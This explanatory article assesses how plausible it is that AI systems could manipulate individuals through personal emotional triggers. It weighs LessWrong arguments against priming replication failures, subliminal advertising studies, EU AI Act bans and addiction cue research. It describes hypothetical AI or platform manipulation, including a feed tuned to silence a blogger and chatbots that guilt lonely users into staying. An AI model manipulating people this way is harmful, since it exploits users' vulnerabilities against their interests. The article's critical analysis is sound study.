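# How plausible are AI attacks that exploit individual emotional triggers?

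## The proposed attack, step by step

Some writers on AI safety fear an attack in which an AI system learns what affects a particular person, then uses subtle cues to steer them into a harmful act. The idea has no settled name. It draws on the psychology of unconscious influence, addiction medicine, research on mood, and recent experiments with persuasive chatbots. The evidence from these fields varies widely in quality, and much of the disagreement about the attack comes from treating that evidence as one body of findings.

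A trigger is a stimulus, such as a song from a parent's funeral, that reliably sets off a strong feeling or urge in a particular person because of that person's history. A cue is a broader term for any sight, sound, word, place or person that can call up a learned response. Manipulation is influencing someone by exploiting biases, emotions or false beliefs, usually with a hidden aim.

### The argument from "clown attacks"

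*AI Safety is Dropping the Ball on Clown Attacks* (2023), by trevor, a user of the forum LessWrong, gives a detailed version of the fear. In a clown attack, someone arranges for disreputable people to be the most visible advocates of an idea, so that everyone else avoids it for fear of looking like them. The trick matters to trevor mainly as proof that the human mind has "zero-days", a computer security term for flaws that attackers can use before defenders know about them.

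According to trevor, evolution built the brain piecemeal, so it probably contains flaws that nobody has catalogued. People share many of these flaws, so what works on some people will tend to work on similar people. Social media companies, and intelligence agencies with access to their data, can watch millions of people react inside an environment the companies control, down to how fast they scroll past a post. They can then run a multi-armed bandit algorithm, which tries several options, counts which ones produce the desired result, and shifts later trials toward those options. This requires a measurable outcome and many attempts, but no theory of why something works. With language models, they can also analyze what people write. From this, trevor concludes that anyone who thinks minds are safe bears the burden of proof.

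Most of this is inferred from what such systems could do. By his own account, trevor cannot know which techniques an algorithm would find, because only a few very large organisations hold the data needed to run it.

The sequel, *Helpful examples to get a sense of modern automated manipulation* (2023), contains hypothetical cases, one of which comes close to an attack on an individual. In it, Western intelligence agencies want to quiet an antiwar blogger in the first months of the war in Ukraine. They consider an ordinary hack too risky, so they tamper with the blogger's news feed instead. Their system uses the blogger's facial expressions to work out which kinds of comments drain the blogger's motivation, then exposes the blogger to more people who write them. When the blogger writes about something else, friendlier readers appear. The blogger gradually stops writing about the war and believes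 the decision was freely made.

In the same post, trevor gave a 95% probability that American, Russian or Chinese companies or agencies had already used such methods to shape opinion on the Ukraine war or Covid. He added in the comments that his model would be false if nothing beyond crude censorship had taken place. That makes the claim testable in principle, but he offered no observed case to support the figure.

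### The objection and the reply

The objection that shaped the dispute came from a reader's comment on trevor's first post. It concerned behavioural priming, the claim that incidental exposure to an idea changes a person's later behaviour without their noticing. The reader wrote that trevor would probably be right if attempts to repeat the famous priming experiments had succeeded. But the reader argued that cues don't reliably steer people even in laboratories, where the experimenter controls nearly everything, and that the brain is noisy and has no zero-days to discover. The reader also pointed to how badly advertisers still target their ads.

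Another reader objected to the software analogy because exploiting people has much smaller effects. A zero-day in an operating system can give an attacker control of the whole machine, while junk food, which exploits human appetite, might lead someone to eat 5% more calories a day. A third reader thought this missed the point, since religions, parties and nations already get people to act against their own interests without a secret backdoor. That is true, and it matters for the discussion of chatbots, but it is an argument for the power of open, sustained influence and gives little support to the idea that a hidden cue would work.

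In reply, trevor called academic psychology an obsolete guide. University researchers can run only a limited number of studies, so they must guess in advance which hypotheses to test, while a platform can try things until something works. On this view, the failed replications show that an old research method is weak, but they show little about what a better-equipped organisation could find.

The reply has some merit, because an experiment that fails with one cue, chosen on the basis of one theory, cannot rule out every other cue. But the reply only weakens the evidence against the attack. Any evidence for the attack would be in private data that trevor has not seen.

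He conceded that if he had seen the objection to the analogy earlier, he would have used the term "zero days" far less or not at all, because the exploits he had in mind are "very squishy and unreliable". He argued instead that the attacks rely on repetition. Any single technique will often fail, so in his view a glance at a screen is safe but an hour a day on social media is not.

This is a different claim from the original one. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. That figure depends on the attempts being independent. If the first 50 failed because the person is not susceptible, the next 50 will fail too. The person may also notice the attempts and grow wary.

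### Five links in a chain

The attack becomes easier to assess once it is in pieces. An attacker, or an AI system acting alone, would have to do five things:

1. **Learn the person's triggers.** The system has to find out what stirs strong feeling in this person, as opposed to people in general.
2. **Choose a cue.** Knowing that a woman grieves for her brother does not settle which word or picture, if any, will bring the grief back today.
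3. **Deliver it.** The cue has to reach her while she is paying attention, and without making her suspicious.
4. **Change an inner state.** Her mood, craving or belief has to shift far enough, and for long enough, to matter.
5. **Turn that state into a harmful act.** She has to do something damaging that she would not otherwise have done.

Each link needs its own evidence. A chatbot that correctly infers someone's worries from their messages has completed only the learning step. Saddening people with a film in a laboratory shows that an inner state can change, but not whether sad people go on to harm themselves or anyone else. The story of the blogger ends with a person giving up a discouraging topic. Evidence that an attack could cause this would not show that it could cause violence, self-injury or a ruinous payment, which are far larger effects.

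The chance that the whole chain holds is the product of the chances at each link, each taken on the assumption that the earlier links have held:

P(attack succeeds) = P(learn) × P(choose) × P(deliver) × P(change state) × P(act)

If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of working once the earlier ones had, the whole attack would succeed about 33% of the time. If the first four steps each had a 90% chance and the last had 2%, it would succeed about 1.3% of the time. These figures are invented, but they show that improving the early steps barely helps an attacker when the last step is the hard one. Impressive results on profiling or message-writing therefore do not by themselves make the attack likely.

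### Primes, learned cues and open pressure

People on both sides of the argument tend to run together three sorts of influence that have little in common beyond the word "cue".

A behavioural prime is a cue that influences a person's behaviour without the person noticing the connection. In the best-known experiment, by the psychologist John Bargh, students solved word puzzles containing words such as "wrinkle" and "cane" and then supposedly walked away more slowly. They saw the words but didn't connect them with their walking. Independent repeats with plans published in advance have largely failed to reproduce such effects, according to Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026).

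A learned cue works through a person's own history, and it doesn't have to be hidden to work, so the person may notice it. A former smoker who smells tobacco and wants a cigarette recognizes the smell and usually knows why they want one.

Open emotional pressure happens in conversation, where the user can see it. For example, a chatbot might tell a lonely user that nobody else understands them, or that it will suffer if they leave. The user reads and understands these words but may not know the aim behind them.

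The priming objection applies only to the first of these, the unnoticed prime. Failed experiments on walking speed are not evidence about whether tobacco smoke makes smokers crave a cigarette, or whether guilt keeps someone in a conversation. The attack's proponents, in turn, cannot use evidence about craving or guilt to show that an unnoticed prime will influence anyone.

Loose use of the word "subliminal" adds to the confusion. trevor's later summary, *(4 min read) An intuitive explanation of the AI influence situation* (2024), quotes a speaker in the documentary *The Social Dilemma* who credits Facebook with raising voter turnout through "subliminal cues". The speaker means that users didn't know anyone was influencing them. Strictly speaking, a subliminal stimulus is too brief or too faint to perceive, but people can also miss the purpose of something they see clearly.

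Even a real bias may be of little use to an attacker. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom trevor cites as an ally, defends many findings about bias in Astral Codex Ten's *Here's Why Automaticity Is Real Actually*. He accepts the collapse of behavioural priming but points out that ordinary priming is easy to demonstrate. In a list of scrambled religious words, most people turn "OGD" into "god" and overlook "dog". He then compares biases to optical illusions, which can be very strong but don't make anyone rich by passing off shacks as mansions, because the strong ones rarely arise in natural settings and people who sense a trick look again.

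### What the numbers mean

Four statistical ideas come up again and again in the evidence. The figures in the examples are invented unless a source is named.

Cohen's *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around their group's average. Suppose people who see a cue rate their craving at 54 out of 100 on average, people who do not see it rate theirs at 50, and the standard deviation is 20 in both groups. Then *d* = (54 − 50) / 20 = 0.2. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 58% of the cue group score above the other group's average when *d* is 0.2, and about 79% do when it is 0.8, compared with 50% when the cue has no effect.

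The odds ratio is used for outcomes that either happen or don't. Suppose 30 of 150 people smoke during an experiment without a cue, so the odds are 30 to 120, or 0.25. With the cue, 50 of 150 smoke, so the odds are 50 to 100, or 0.5. The odds ratio is 2, although the number of smokers rose by only two thirds. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. For a very rare act, an odds ratio of 2 might mean a rise from 1 person in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, so an odds ratio for a harmful act means little without the starting rate.

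A close replication repeats a study using the original method as nearly as possible, preferably with many more people. For example, an original experiment might have 30 people per group and find a *d* of 0.6. With so few people, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.1 and 1.1. If a replication with 500 people per group finds 0.03, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.15, that rules out anything near the original result. Checking only whether both studies point the same way is not enough, since a true effect of zero would produce a match half the time.

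Publication bias means that positive results get published more often than null ones. Suppose 200 teams test a useless cue, again with 30 people per group. By chance, about five will get a statistically significant result in the direction they hoped for, which in a study that small requires an effect larger than roughly *d* = 0.5. If journals publish only those five, readers will see a consistent, medium-sized effect that doesn't exist.

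A real case comes from research on nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented, such as a different default option. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* describes how the economists DellaVigna and Linos compared nudge trials in academic journals with the complete records of two "nudge units", teams that run such trials for public bodies. The journal trials raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points, while the units' 126 trials, on 23 million people, raised it by 1.4 points. DellaVigna and Linos attributed the gap mainly to selective publication and to academic studies too small to give reliable estimates. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected a large pooled analysis of nudge studies and found no remaining evidence of an overall effect. That probably doesn't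 hold for every type of nudge. Alexander cites data from 13 million New York taxi rides in which the tip options on the payment screen clearly changed what passengers paid.

The nudge trials are also relevant to trevor's reply about outdated psychology. When researchers moved from small academic studies to trials on millions of people, the effects got smaller. This is only a partial test, because people designed the nudges for whole populations, and no algorithm searched for each person's weak point. But it doesn't support the idea that academic studies understate what cues can do.

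### Why an average does not describe a person

None of these statistics predicts what one individual will do. *Causal quartets* (Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy, 2023) illustrates this with four graphs that all show an average effect of 0.1. In the first, everyone shifts by exactly 0.1. In the second, everyone shifts by between 0 and 0.2. In the third, large shifts in both directions mostly cancel out. In the fourth, a few people shift a great deal and nearly everyone else doesn't change.

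The worked example is a drug that raises survival from 30% to 55%. Out of 1,000 patients, perhaps 300 would live either way, 450 would die either way, and the drug saves the other 250. The 25-point benefit is an average that no individual patient receives. The drug would produce the same average if it saved 350 people and killed 100.

An average effect near zero in a cue experiment does not prove that nobody is vulnerable, since a few strong responders could be hidden among hundreds of people who feel nothing. Even if the average effect is substantial, an attacker can't tell from it whether the chosen target is a responder, and some targets may react in the opposite direction. The experiment cannot show how the cue affects a particular person, because nobody can observe the same person at the same moment both with and without it. Even working out which *kinds* of people respond takes 16 times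 as many participants as detecting the average effect, under assumptions that Gelman and colleagues consider reasonable.

The average also depends on who took part. Researchers often recruit the people they expect to respond most strongly, which is sensible when they want to find out whether an effect exists. An experiment on heavy smokers will probably show more craving than the same experiment on passers-by, so an attacker who uses the smokers' average to predict a stranger's response is likely to overestimate it.

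## Unnoticed cues: behavioural priming and subliminal messages

An attacker would benefit from cues that work unnoticed, because people don't resist an influence they don't suspect. For about fifteen years after 1996, many psychologists believed that behavioural priming provided such cues. They had extended a real effect, semantic priming, well beyond the evidence.

### From a word to an action

In semantic priming, people recognize a word faster after a related one, such as "doctor" after "nurse" rather than after "cat". The usual explanation, called spreading activation, is that memory links related concepts, so reading "nurse" partly activates "doctor" before the word appears. The gain is typically a few hundredths of a second, but reliable. *Measuring the semantic priming effect across many languages* (2025) tested 25,163 people in 19 languages and found that they responded faster after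 related words, though the size of the effect varied between languages.

Behavioural priming adds a further step, in which the active concept influences what a person does. Psychologists call this the perception–behaviour link, and it resembles William James's suggestion in 1890 that picturing an act inclines a person to perform it. In the walking experiment, a word such as "wrinkle" had to call up the idea of old people, that idea had to call up slowness, and the idea of slowness had to make the students walk more slowly. Other experiments relied on a less direct link between the prime and the behaviour. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which people primed with the word "professor" did 13% better on a trivia test than people primed with "soccer hooligans".

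A competing theory is that a prime activates a goal the person already has, such as doing well or being polite. If primes only activate existing goals, they could not make people do something they have no wish to do.

Neither account gets much help from semantic priming, which stops at recognition. Someone who reads "doctor" slightly faster does not book an appointment.

### The elderly-walking experiment

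John Bargh and two colleagues published the walking experiment in 1996. Students rearranged scrambled words into sentences, and half of them got lists that included words associated with old age. An accomplice then timed each student walking down the corridor. Bargh's team ran the experiment twice, with 30 students each time, and found effects of *d* = 1.04 and *d* = 0.79. The first effect, which is very large for a handful of words, implies that about 85% of the primed students walked more slowly than the average unprimed student.

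Later studies soon found weaker effects. In 1998 Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues ran the same comparison twice and got effects of 0.25 and 0.29, neither statistically significant. They were mainly testing whether thinking about one old person, the Dutch Queen Mother, would make people walk faster, and they attributed the weak result to an extra task in their procedure. Psychologist Ulrich Schimmack's blog, Replication Index, describes more such cases. A 2002 paper found the effect only in highly self-conscious people, a 2006 paper got a non-significant 0.23, and a 2008 paper got −0.05. A 2011 paper, however, found a strong effect of 0.70. Journals presented the weak results as discoveries about when priming works, so few readers saw them as failures to reproduce the original.

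Replication Index pooled the 15 tests available by 2012, corrected for publication bias, and estimated an effect of *d* = 0.42, with a plausible range from −0.01 to 0.71. If 0.42 were the true effect, an experiment with 30 people would reach significance only about 20% of the time, and two in a row would do so about 4% of the time. Bargh's two successes were therefore either lucky or due to something peculiar to his set-up.

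The best-known failed replication came from Brussels, where Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, tested 120 students. They replaced the stopwatch with hidden infrared sensors and sealed the puzzles in envelopes so that the experimenters could not tell which version each student got. The primed students took 6.27 seconds to cover the distance and the others 6.39. This small difference was in the opposite direction to the one predicted and was well within chance.

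The team then asked whether an experimenter's expectations could produce the effect. They recruited ten students as experimenters and told half of them that primed participants would walk slowly, and the other half that they would walk fast. To make this convincing, the first "participant" each experimenter met was an accomplice who behaved as predicted. This time the experimenters also knew who had received the old-age words. The 50 real participants then walked as follows, according to the sensors:

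| | Primed | Not primed |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter expected slow walking | 6.95 s | 6.52 s |
| Experimenter expected fast walking | 6.07 s | 6.01 s |

Participants primed with words about old age walked more slowly only when the experimenter expected them to. The experimenters' stopwatch readings were skewed further toward their expectations. Experimenters who expected primed participants to walk faster recorded them as clearly faster than unprimed participants, but sensors did not detect this difference.

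This does not prove that Bargh's experimenters caused his result, though people often cite it as proof. Bargh later said that his experimenter had not known who was primed. Expectation alone did not explain all of the Brussels results either, since primed participants did not speed up for experimenters who expected speed, and Doyen and colleagues concluded that a prime may need a supportive setting. This second experiment had only five experimenters on each side and could mislead as easily as the original, so the sealed-envelope experiment is better evidence. Still, the largest difference in the table is between the rows. Participants, primed or not, walked more slowly for an experimenter who expected slowness, which suggests that they were responding more to a live person's manner than to words in a puzzle.

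Bargh also argued that Doyen's team had used so many old-age words that participants might have noticed the theme, and that Belgian students might not associate age with slowness. The first objection has some support, because when the team asked primed students which of four pictured kinds of people the puzzle had concerned, the students chose the old person more often than chance would predict. The second is weaker, because the team had surveyed 80 people to find words that Belgians associate with age. Team member Axel Cleeremans later said that they had run another experiment to address Bargh's objections and again found no effect.

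The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had featured priming prominently in his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, urged the leading priming researchers to settle the matter themselves with large, rigorous replications. They never ran such a study, though 400 participants would have given them about a 98% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.40.

### Hostile words in 29 laboratories

Hostile priming is closer to the feared attack than priming of walking speed, since someone trying to provoke violence would want the target to see hostility in other people. In 1979 Thomas Srull and Robert Wyer had people unscramble phrases, many of them aggressive, and then read about a man who behaved in ambiguous ways. Those who had unscrambled more aggressive phrases rated him as more hostile, by about 3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. When 26 laboratories repeated the procedure in 2018, the difference was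 0.07 points.

Critics replied that those laboratories had tested people in crowded lecture halls, where distraction could have masked the effect. *A Multi-Site Collaborative Study of the Hostile Priming Effect*, by McCarthy, Gervais and colleagues (2021), was designed to address that objection and several others. It reported results from 29 research teams, nearly all of which worked in quiet laboratories. Each team was to run a close replication and a second version with phrases and a story it had tested beforehand on its local population. Two statisticians analyzed the data without knowing which group had seen the hostile phrases.

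The close replication gave *d* = 0.09, with a plausible range from −0.04 to 0.22, and the locally adapted version gave 0.06, with a range from −0.04 to 0.15. The same data showed that men were about 8 cm taller than women and that people who called reading a hobby had read more books, so participants were not filling in the forms at random. The teams dropped about a third of the participants for incomplete answers, failed attention checks or suspicion about the purpose, and they dropped more from the hostile group (38% against 30% in the close replication), which is a weakness.

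These ranges rule out the effect of 0.35 that researchers expected from an earlier pooled analysis, but not an effect of about 0.1. Even an effect of that size would only show a change in participants' opinions of a stranger in a story, since the experiment didn't measure how they treated anyone.

### Two syntheses of one literature

Two careful attempts to pool the research reached opposite conclusions about whether these two cases are typical. In *Priming Behavior* (2023), Dai, Yang and colleagues combined 351 studies that exposed people to an incidental prime and then measured their behaviour. They found an average effect of *d* = 0.37 and called priming a real and robust phenomenon.

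Mac Giolla and colleagues counted only close replications and found 70, covering 49 original findings. Teams that included an original researcher succeeded in 12 of 18 attempts, with an average effect of 0.40. None of the 52 attempts by other teams succeeded, and their average effect was 0.002, with a plausible range from −0.03 to 0.03.

Small samples cannot explain the 52 failures. The unsuccessful replications had a median of 132 participants, which gives a study slightly better than an even chance of detecting an effect of 0.37. If the true effect were that large, 52 straight failures would be about as surprising as 52 coin tosses all landing heads. If the true effect were zero, one or two replications would be likely to succeed by chance, and there would be no successes about a quarter of the time. The results also varied no more than chance alone would make them vary, which is evidence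 against the idea that some of the primes worked and others didn't.

Both averages can be correct because they describe different collections of studies. Dai and colleagues mostly pooled original experiments that researchers had not registered in advance, and journals rarely publish such experiments when they show no effect. The original studies behind Mac Giolla and colleagues' replications had about 63 participants on average. With samples that small, only effects above roughly *d* = 0.5 would reach significance, and the effects those studies reported averaged 0.72.

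Dai and colleagues' figures show signs of this selection. Unpublished effects averaged 0.26, against 0.39 for published ones. The 13 effects from preregistered studies, in which researchers committed to a plan before seeing the data, averaged 0.02. Statistical corrections for missing studies gave estimates from 0.27, if journals favour significant results in either direction, down to 0.03, if they severely favour results in the predicted direction. The second assumption seems closer to how journals treat a popular theory, though the severity is a guess. Another method still left an effect of 0.14 when journals were assumed to be 10,000 times more likely to publish a success than a failure. These methods correct for unpublished studies, but they do much less to correct for researchers trying several analyses and reporting the one that worked.

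Dai and colleagues reply that 13 preregistered effects are too few to decide anything. That is true of the 13 alone, but they are much harder to dismiss alongside 52 independent failures.

The positive pooled average also has a more innocent explanation. Replication Index's *Priming*, a 2026 critique, points out that most of the pooled experiments used visible primes, which can influence people through ordinary conscious thought. About 84% of the effects came from visible primes, and only about 38% came from studies that questioned participants step by step about what they had noticed. In one experiment, the prime for rudeness was watching the experimenter speak rudely to someone. Participants who then became ruder may simply have concluded that people in that room behave that way.

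The effects also vary widely around the average. Given the variation Dai and colleagues report, the true effect in a new experiment of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 1.15. Someone who picked a prime from this literature could not count on it to push people in the intended direction.

The 12 successful replications by original authors have several possible explanations. Those authors may use techniques that their methods sections don't describe. They may also have more freedom in analysis, or convey their expectations to participants, as the Brussels experimenters did. Of the 27 preregistered replications, 1 succeeded, compared with 11 of the other 43. This difference favours the last two explanations, though it can't cleanly separate the possibilities.

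### The defenders' replies

Defenders of priming often appeal to hidden moderators, unknown features of the setting that determine whether the effect occurs. A word that suggested ambition to American students in 1996 might suggest nothing to Dutch students in 2015. Albarracin and Dai, in *Priming Effects on Behavior and Priming Behavioral Concepts*, add that replicators tend to pick old, famous studies on unclear grounds and often fail to check that the prime still calls up the intended idea. They cite a multi-laboratory repeat of Albarracin's own work in which the check showed that the words had not activated the right concepts.

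This is a fair complaint about any single failure, and the 35 findings that independent teams tested were not a random sample of the field. But Mac Giolla and colleagues note that more than 160 researchers took part in the independent replications, and that every one of the 52 attempts would have had to run into some hidden obstacle. If any failure can be explained this way, no replication could show that the theory is wrong.

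Hidden moderators would hinder an attacker anyway. If the effect depends on details that experts can't specify after decades of work, an attacker can't reliably arrange them around a stranger. The LessWrong author trevor would reply that an algorithm can find working combinations without understanding them. But the algorithm would still need to distinguish working cues from useless ones. Detecting an effect of *d* = 0.05 with 80% reliability takes about 6,300 people in each group. A large platform has that many users, but the findings would describe users in general, and no single target could supply so many trials.

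Low engagement is another possible explanation. Baumeister, Bushman and Tice (2023), in *Multi-Site Replications in Social Psychology*, reviewed 36 multi-laboratory projects in social psychology and counted four clear successes. They suspect that many participants were barely paying attention, since the projects often had to discard 20% to 40% of their data. They also argue that researchers repeating someone else's study have little reason to run it carefully, and that projects in which participants dealt with a live person did much better. All three have a stake in the older literature, but they report that only one of the 17 multi-laboratory priming attempts they list succeeded. They distrust that one because it called people "consumers" instead of "individuals" and then asked whether they would conserve water, which is the opposite of consuming it.

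If priming needs an absorbed, motivated participant, then slipping a word into a news feed is a bad way to prime someone. A long conversation would hold attention better, but what is said openly in it can influence people without any hidden prime.

The most interesting defence of priming is that its effect depends on how much people value the primed goal. A 2016 pooled analysis, summarized by Albarracin and Dai, found an average effect of 0.35 and stronger effects when people valued the goal. Dai and colleagues later confirmed this only in part. Raising a goal's value made almost no difference, with an effect of 0.40 where experimenters had raised it and 0.38 where they had left it alone. Where they had lowered it, the effect was negative, at −0.45. This negative estimate is shaky because few studies tried to lower a goal's value. If it holds, it counts against the attack, since a prime would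 do little to people who don't want the outcome and might even push them the other way.

Albarracin and Dai also overstate the effect. They convert 0.35 into an odds ratio of 1.89 and say that a primed person is close to twice as likely to perform the behaviour. But if half of unprimed people would do something, an odds ratio of 1.89 means that only about 65% of primed people would. This calculation also depends on the uncorrected average being accurate.

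### Messages too brief to see

Most of the primes above were plainly visible. Subliminal messages owe their reputation to a hoax. In 1957 the American market researcher James Vicary claimed that he had flashed "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" on a cinema screen in New Jersey for a fraction of a millisecond at a time, and that popcorn sales had risen by more than half and Coca-Cola sales by 18%. The story caused a public outcry, but Vicary never produced proper data, and in 1962 he admitted to the magazine *Advertising Age* that he had collected too little to be meaningful.

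The brain can partly register a stimulus that the person cannot report seeing. A 2009 pooled analysis listed by Dai and colleagues found that hidden words helped people process related words, with an average effect of *d* = 0.80. This finding needs some caution, because Replication Index notes that many subliminal effects have proved hard to repeat and that participants may sometimes have glimpsed the stimulus. The effect is also semantic priming again, so the measured benefit is in processing words.

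The evidence that subliminal messages affect buying is far weaker. In 1996 Charles Trappey pooled 23 studies of subliminal advertising and consumer choice and found a correlation of about 0.06 (a *d* of roughly 0.12). At that size, about 55% of people shown the hidden message would favour the product more than the average person who wasn't shown it, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

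Later experimenters thought that a hidden message might work on people who already felt a need. In 2002 Erin Strahan, Steven Spencer and Mark Zanna asked students not to drink for some hours, let half of them drink, and then flashed either thirst-related words such as "dry" or neutral words, too quickly to read. Among students who were still thirsty, those shown the thirst-related words drank more in a supposed taste test. The words made no difference to students who had already drunk.

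Johan Karremans, Wolfgang Stroebe and Jasper Claus applied the idea to a brand in 2006. While participants looked for odd letters on a screen, the computer repeatedly flashed either "Lipton Ice" or a meaningless string of letters for 23 milliseconds. Participants then chose between Lipton Ice and a mineral water. The hidden brand name made thirsty people more likely to choose the iced tea and had little effect on the rest. In 2011, a team including Karremans and Stroebe reported that the flash made people more likely to choose a brand they did not habitually drink, but had no effect when they already chose the brand by habit.

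These experiments are more believable than Vicary's claim, partly because the cue needs to have so little influence. The person is thirsty, a drink is on offer, the choice comes within minutes, and either option is acceptable. But the samples were small, and the 2011 support came from the same circle of researchers. Mac Giolla and colleagues found that priming effects tend to hold up when the same researchers retest them. Dai and colleagues report a slightly higher average effect for subliminal primes (0.41) than for visible ones (0.36), but the difference is well within chance, and both figures come from the same selected literature.

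The evidence seems to support, at most, a slight and brief tilt between near-equal options, toward something the person already wants. The effect may be zero. Even if it is real, the cue doesn't create the underlying desire, such as thirst, and none of these experiments shows that a flashed word could create a wish to do harm. A drug cue is different because it gets its force from a long history of use and works when the person sees it clearly.

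### What European law prohibits

The European Union has nevertheless banned the technique. Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, prohibits the sale or use of AI that uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI that exploits a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation.

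Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that each ban applies only if several conditions all hold. Under point (a), the system must have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour by impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, and it must be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A flashed brand name that shifts a few thirsty people from water to iced tea would probably not meet the harm condition. EU media law is stricter in this respect. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes that the Audiovisual Media Services Directive forbids commercial communications that use subliminal techniques.

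The Act does not define "subliminal", and the European Commission's guidelines read the word more broadly than psychologists do. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the guidelines describe subliminal techniques as covert influence that gets past a person's rational defences, but they also include cases in which the person knows about the technique and still can't resist it. On this reading, the ban covers more than messages like a word flashed for 23 milliseconds, including some influences that are better supported by evidence than subliminal messages are.

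The manipulation bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the Commission adopted its non-binding guidelines two days later. Article 5 has since gained a ban on AI that makes sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine for breaking this ban as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the same maximum applies to the manipulation bans.

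Point (b) covers vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a social or economic situation. Grief for a dead brother is none of these, so an AI that exploited it in a healthy, financially secure adult might fall outside point (b). A prosecutor would then have to rely on point (a) and show that the system used a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. That is easier when there is a record of what a chatbot said than when the alleged trigger is a picture in a feed.

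## Learned cues that bring on craving

The smell of tobacco or the sight of a syringe can make someone want a drug long after they last took it. Addiction researchers call the craving and bodily response to such cues "cue reactivity", and they have measured it in thousands of people. Their work is the best evidence that a cue can change what a person wants, but it is weaker evidence that the cue changes what the person then does.

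### How a cue gets its force

A drug affects the body without any learning, but people also learn to respond to the circumstances in which they take it. They tend to take drugs in the same few places, with the same objects and often in the same company. After repeated pairings, the brain treats these as cues that the drug is coming and begins to respond to the cues alone, much as Ivan Pavlov's dogs salivated at a sound that had come before food. When a cue returns, the person may feel craving, a strong desire for the drug and one of the diagnostic criteria for substance use disorder. The body becomes aroused, and the brain releases dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward, in a region called the ventral striatum. Laboratory animals that encounter such a cue start seeking the drug.

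A standard model of this learning, published by the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner in 1972, fits in one line. Let V be the strength of the association between cue and drug, *a* the speed of learning, and λ either 1 (the drug follows the cue) or 0 (it doesn't). Each encounter with the cue changes V by

ΔV = *a* × (λ − V)

If *a* is 0.2, a value chosen for illustration, V rises from 0 to 0.67 after five pairings and 0.89 after ten. Without any pairings V stays at 0, so a picture of a crack pipe should cause little craving in someone who has never used crack.

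The model also predicts that a cue loses its effect if it keeps appearing without the drug. Cue exposure therapy tries to achieve this, but the learned response is harder to remove than the formula suggests. *Virtual reality cue exposure as an add-on to smoking cessation group therapy* reports a trial in which adding exposure to smoking cues in virtual reality did not help more people quit than adding relaxation training did. The researchers suspected that four sessions were too few for smokers with strong cravings.

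Unlike a behavioural prime, a drug cue works only on someone who has a history with the drug, and that person usually notices it. Someone who notices a cue can do something about it, and treatment programmes already teach patients to avoid the "people, places and things" they connect with drugs and to wait for a craving to pass.

### What 237 studies add up to

The largest synthesis of this research, a 2022 meta-analysis, pooled results from 237 studies of 51,788 people, 21,216 of whom had a confirmed substance use disorder. Each study measured something about cues or craving, then measured drug use or relapse anywhere from the same day to more than six months later. The overall odds ratio linking these measures to later use or relapse was 2.05, with a plausible range from 1.94 to 2.15.

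The meta-analysis describes this as a doubling of the odds of drug use for every one-unit rise in cues or craving, but the studies used many different scales, so a "unit" does not mean the same thing across them. The result is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.2, or a Cohen's *d* of about 0.40. At that correlation, the measures account for roughly 4% of the variation in later drug use.

That is hardly larger than the uncorrected average of 0.37 that Dai and colleagues found for behavioural priming, so the same suspicion of publication bias is in order. Small studies scatter more widely than large ones, but they should scatter about equally in both directions. In this collection, small studies with weak or negative results were scarce. A method called trim-and-fill estimated how many were missing, added 114 imaginary ones to restore the balance, and brought the odds ratio down to 1.31,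 with a range from 1.25 to 1.38. In terms of *d*, that is about 0.15. (The discussion section once gives the corrected figure as 1.03, which would mean almost no effect, but this looks like a misprint, since the abstract and the results both give 1.31.)

The trim-and-fill correction may be too large. When studies differ this much in drug, setting and patients, their results can scatter unevenly even if none are missing, and the method can't distinguish between these causes. The correction still deserves more weight than the meta-analysis's estimate that it would take 180,092 unpublished null studies to make the overall result statistically insignificant. That estimate assumes the unpublished studies average zero effect, although selective publication would be most likely to hide negative results. It also covers only statistical significance, and an effect can be significant but too small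 to matter.

The evidence that cues bring on craving is stronger than the evidence that craving leads to use. In *A Meta-Analysis of Cue Reactivity in Tobacco Cigarette Smokers*, Betts, Dowd and colleagues pooled 249 effects from 128 publications and found that smoking cues increased craving, with an effect size equivalent to a Cohen's *d* of 0.71. At that effect size, about 76% of smokers who have just seen a smoking cue would report more craving than the average smoker who has seen something neutral. Bodily measures showed smaller effects or none. This may mean that heart rate and sweating are poor measures of craving, or that some smokers report the craving they think the experimenter expects. Such reporting could explain part of the difference, but it seems unlikely to explain an effect this large in so many studies.

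### Showing someone a cue and measuring their craving

The 2022 meta-analysis combines four kinds of evidence, and most of it doesn't involve showing anyone anything.

| What researchers measured first | Odds ratio for later drug use or relapse | Plausible range | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether people saw a drug cue or a neutral one | 2.28 | 1.88–2.76 | 34 |
| Bodily or brain response to a cue | 2.15 | 1.62–2.86 | 25 |
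| Craving reported in response to a cue | 3.01 | 2.50–3.63 | 58 |
| Craving reported with no cue shown | 2.16 | 1.98–2.37 | 166 |

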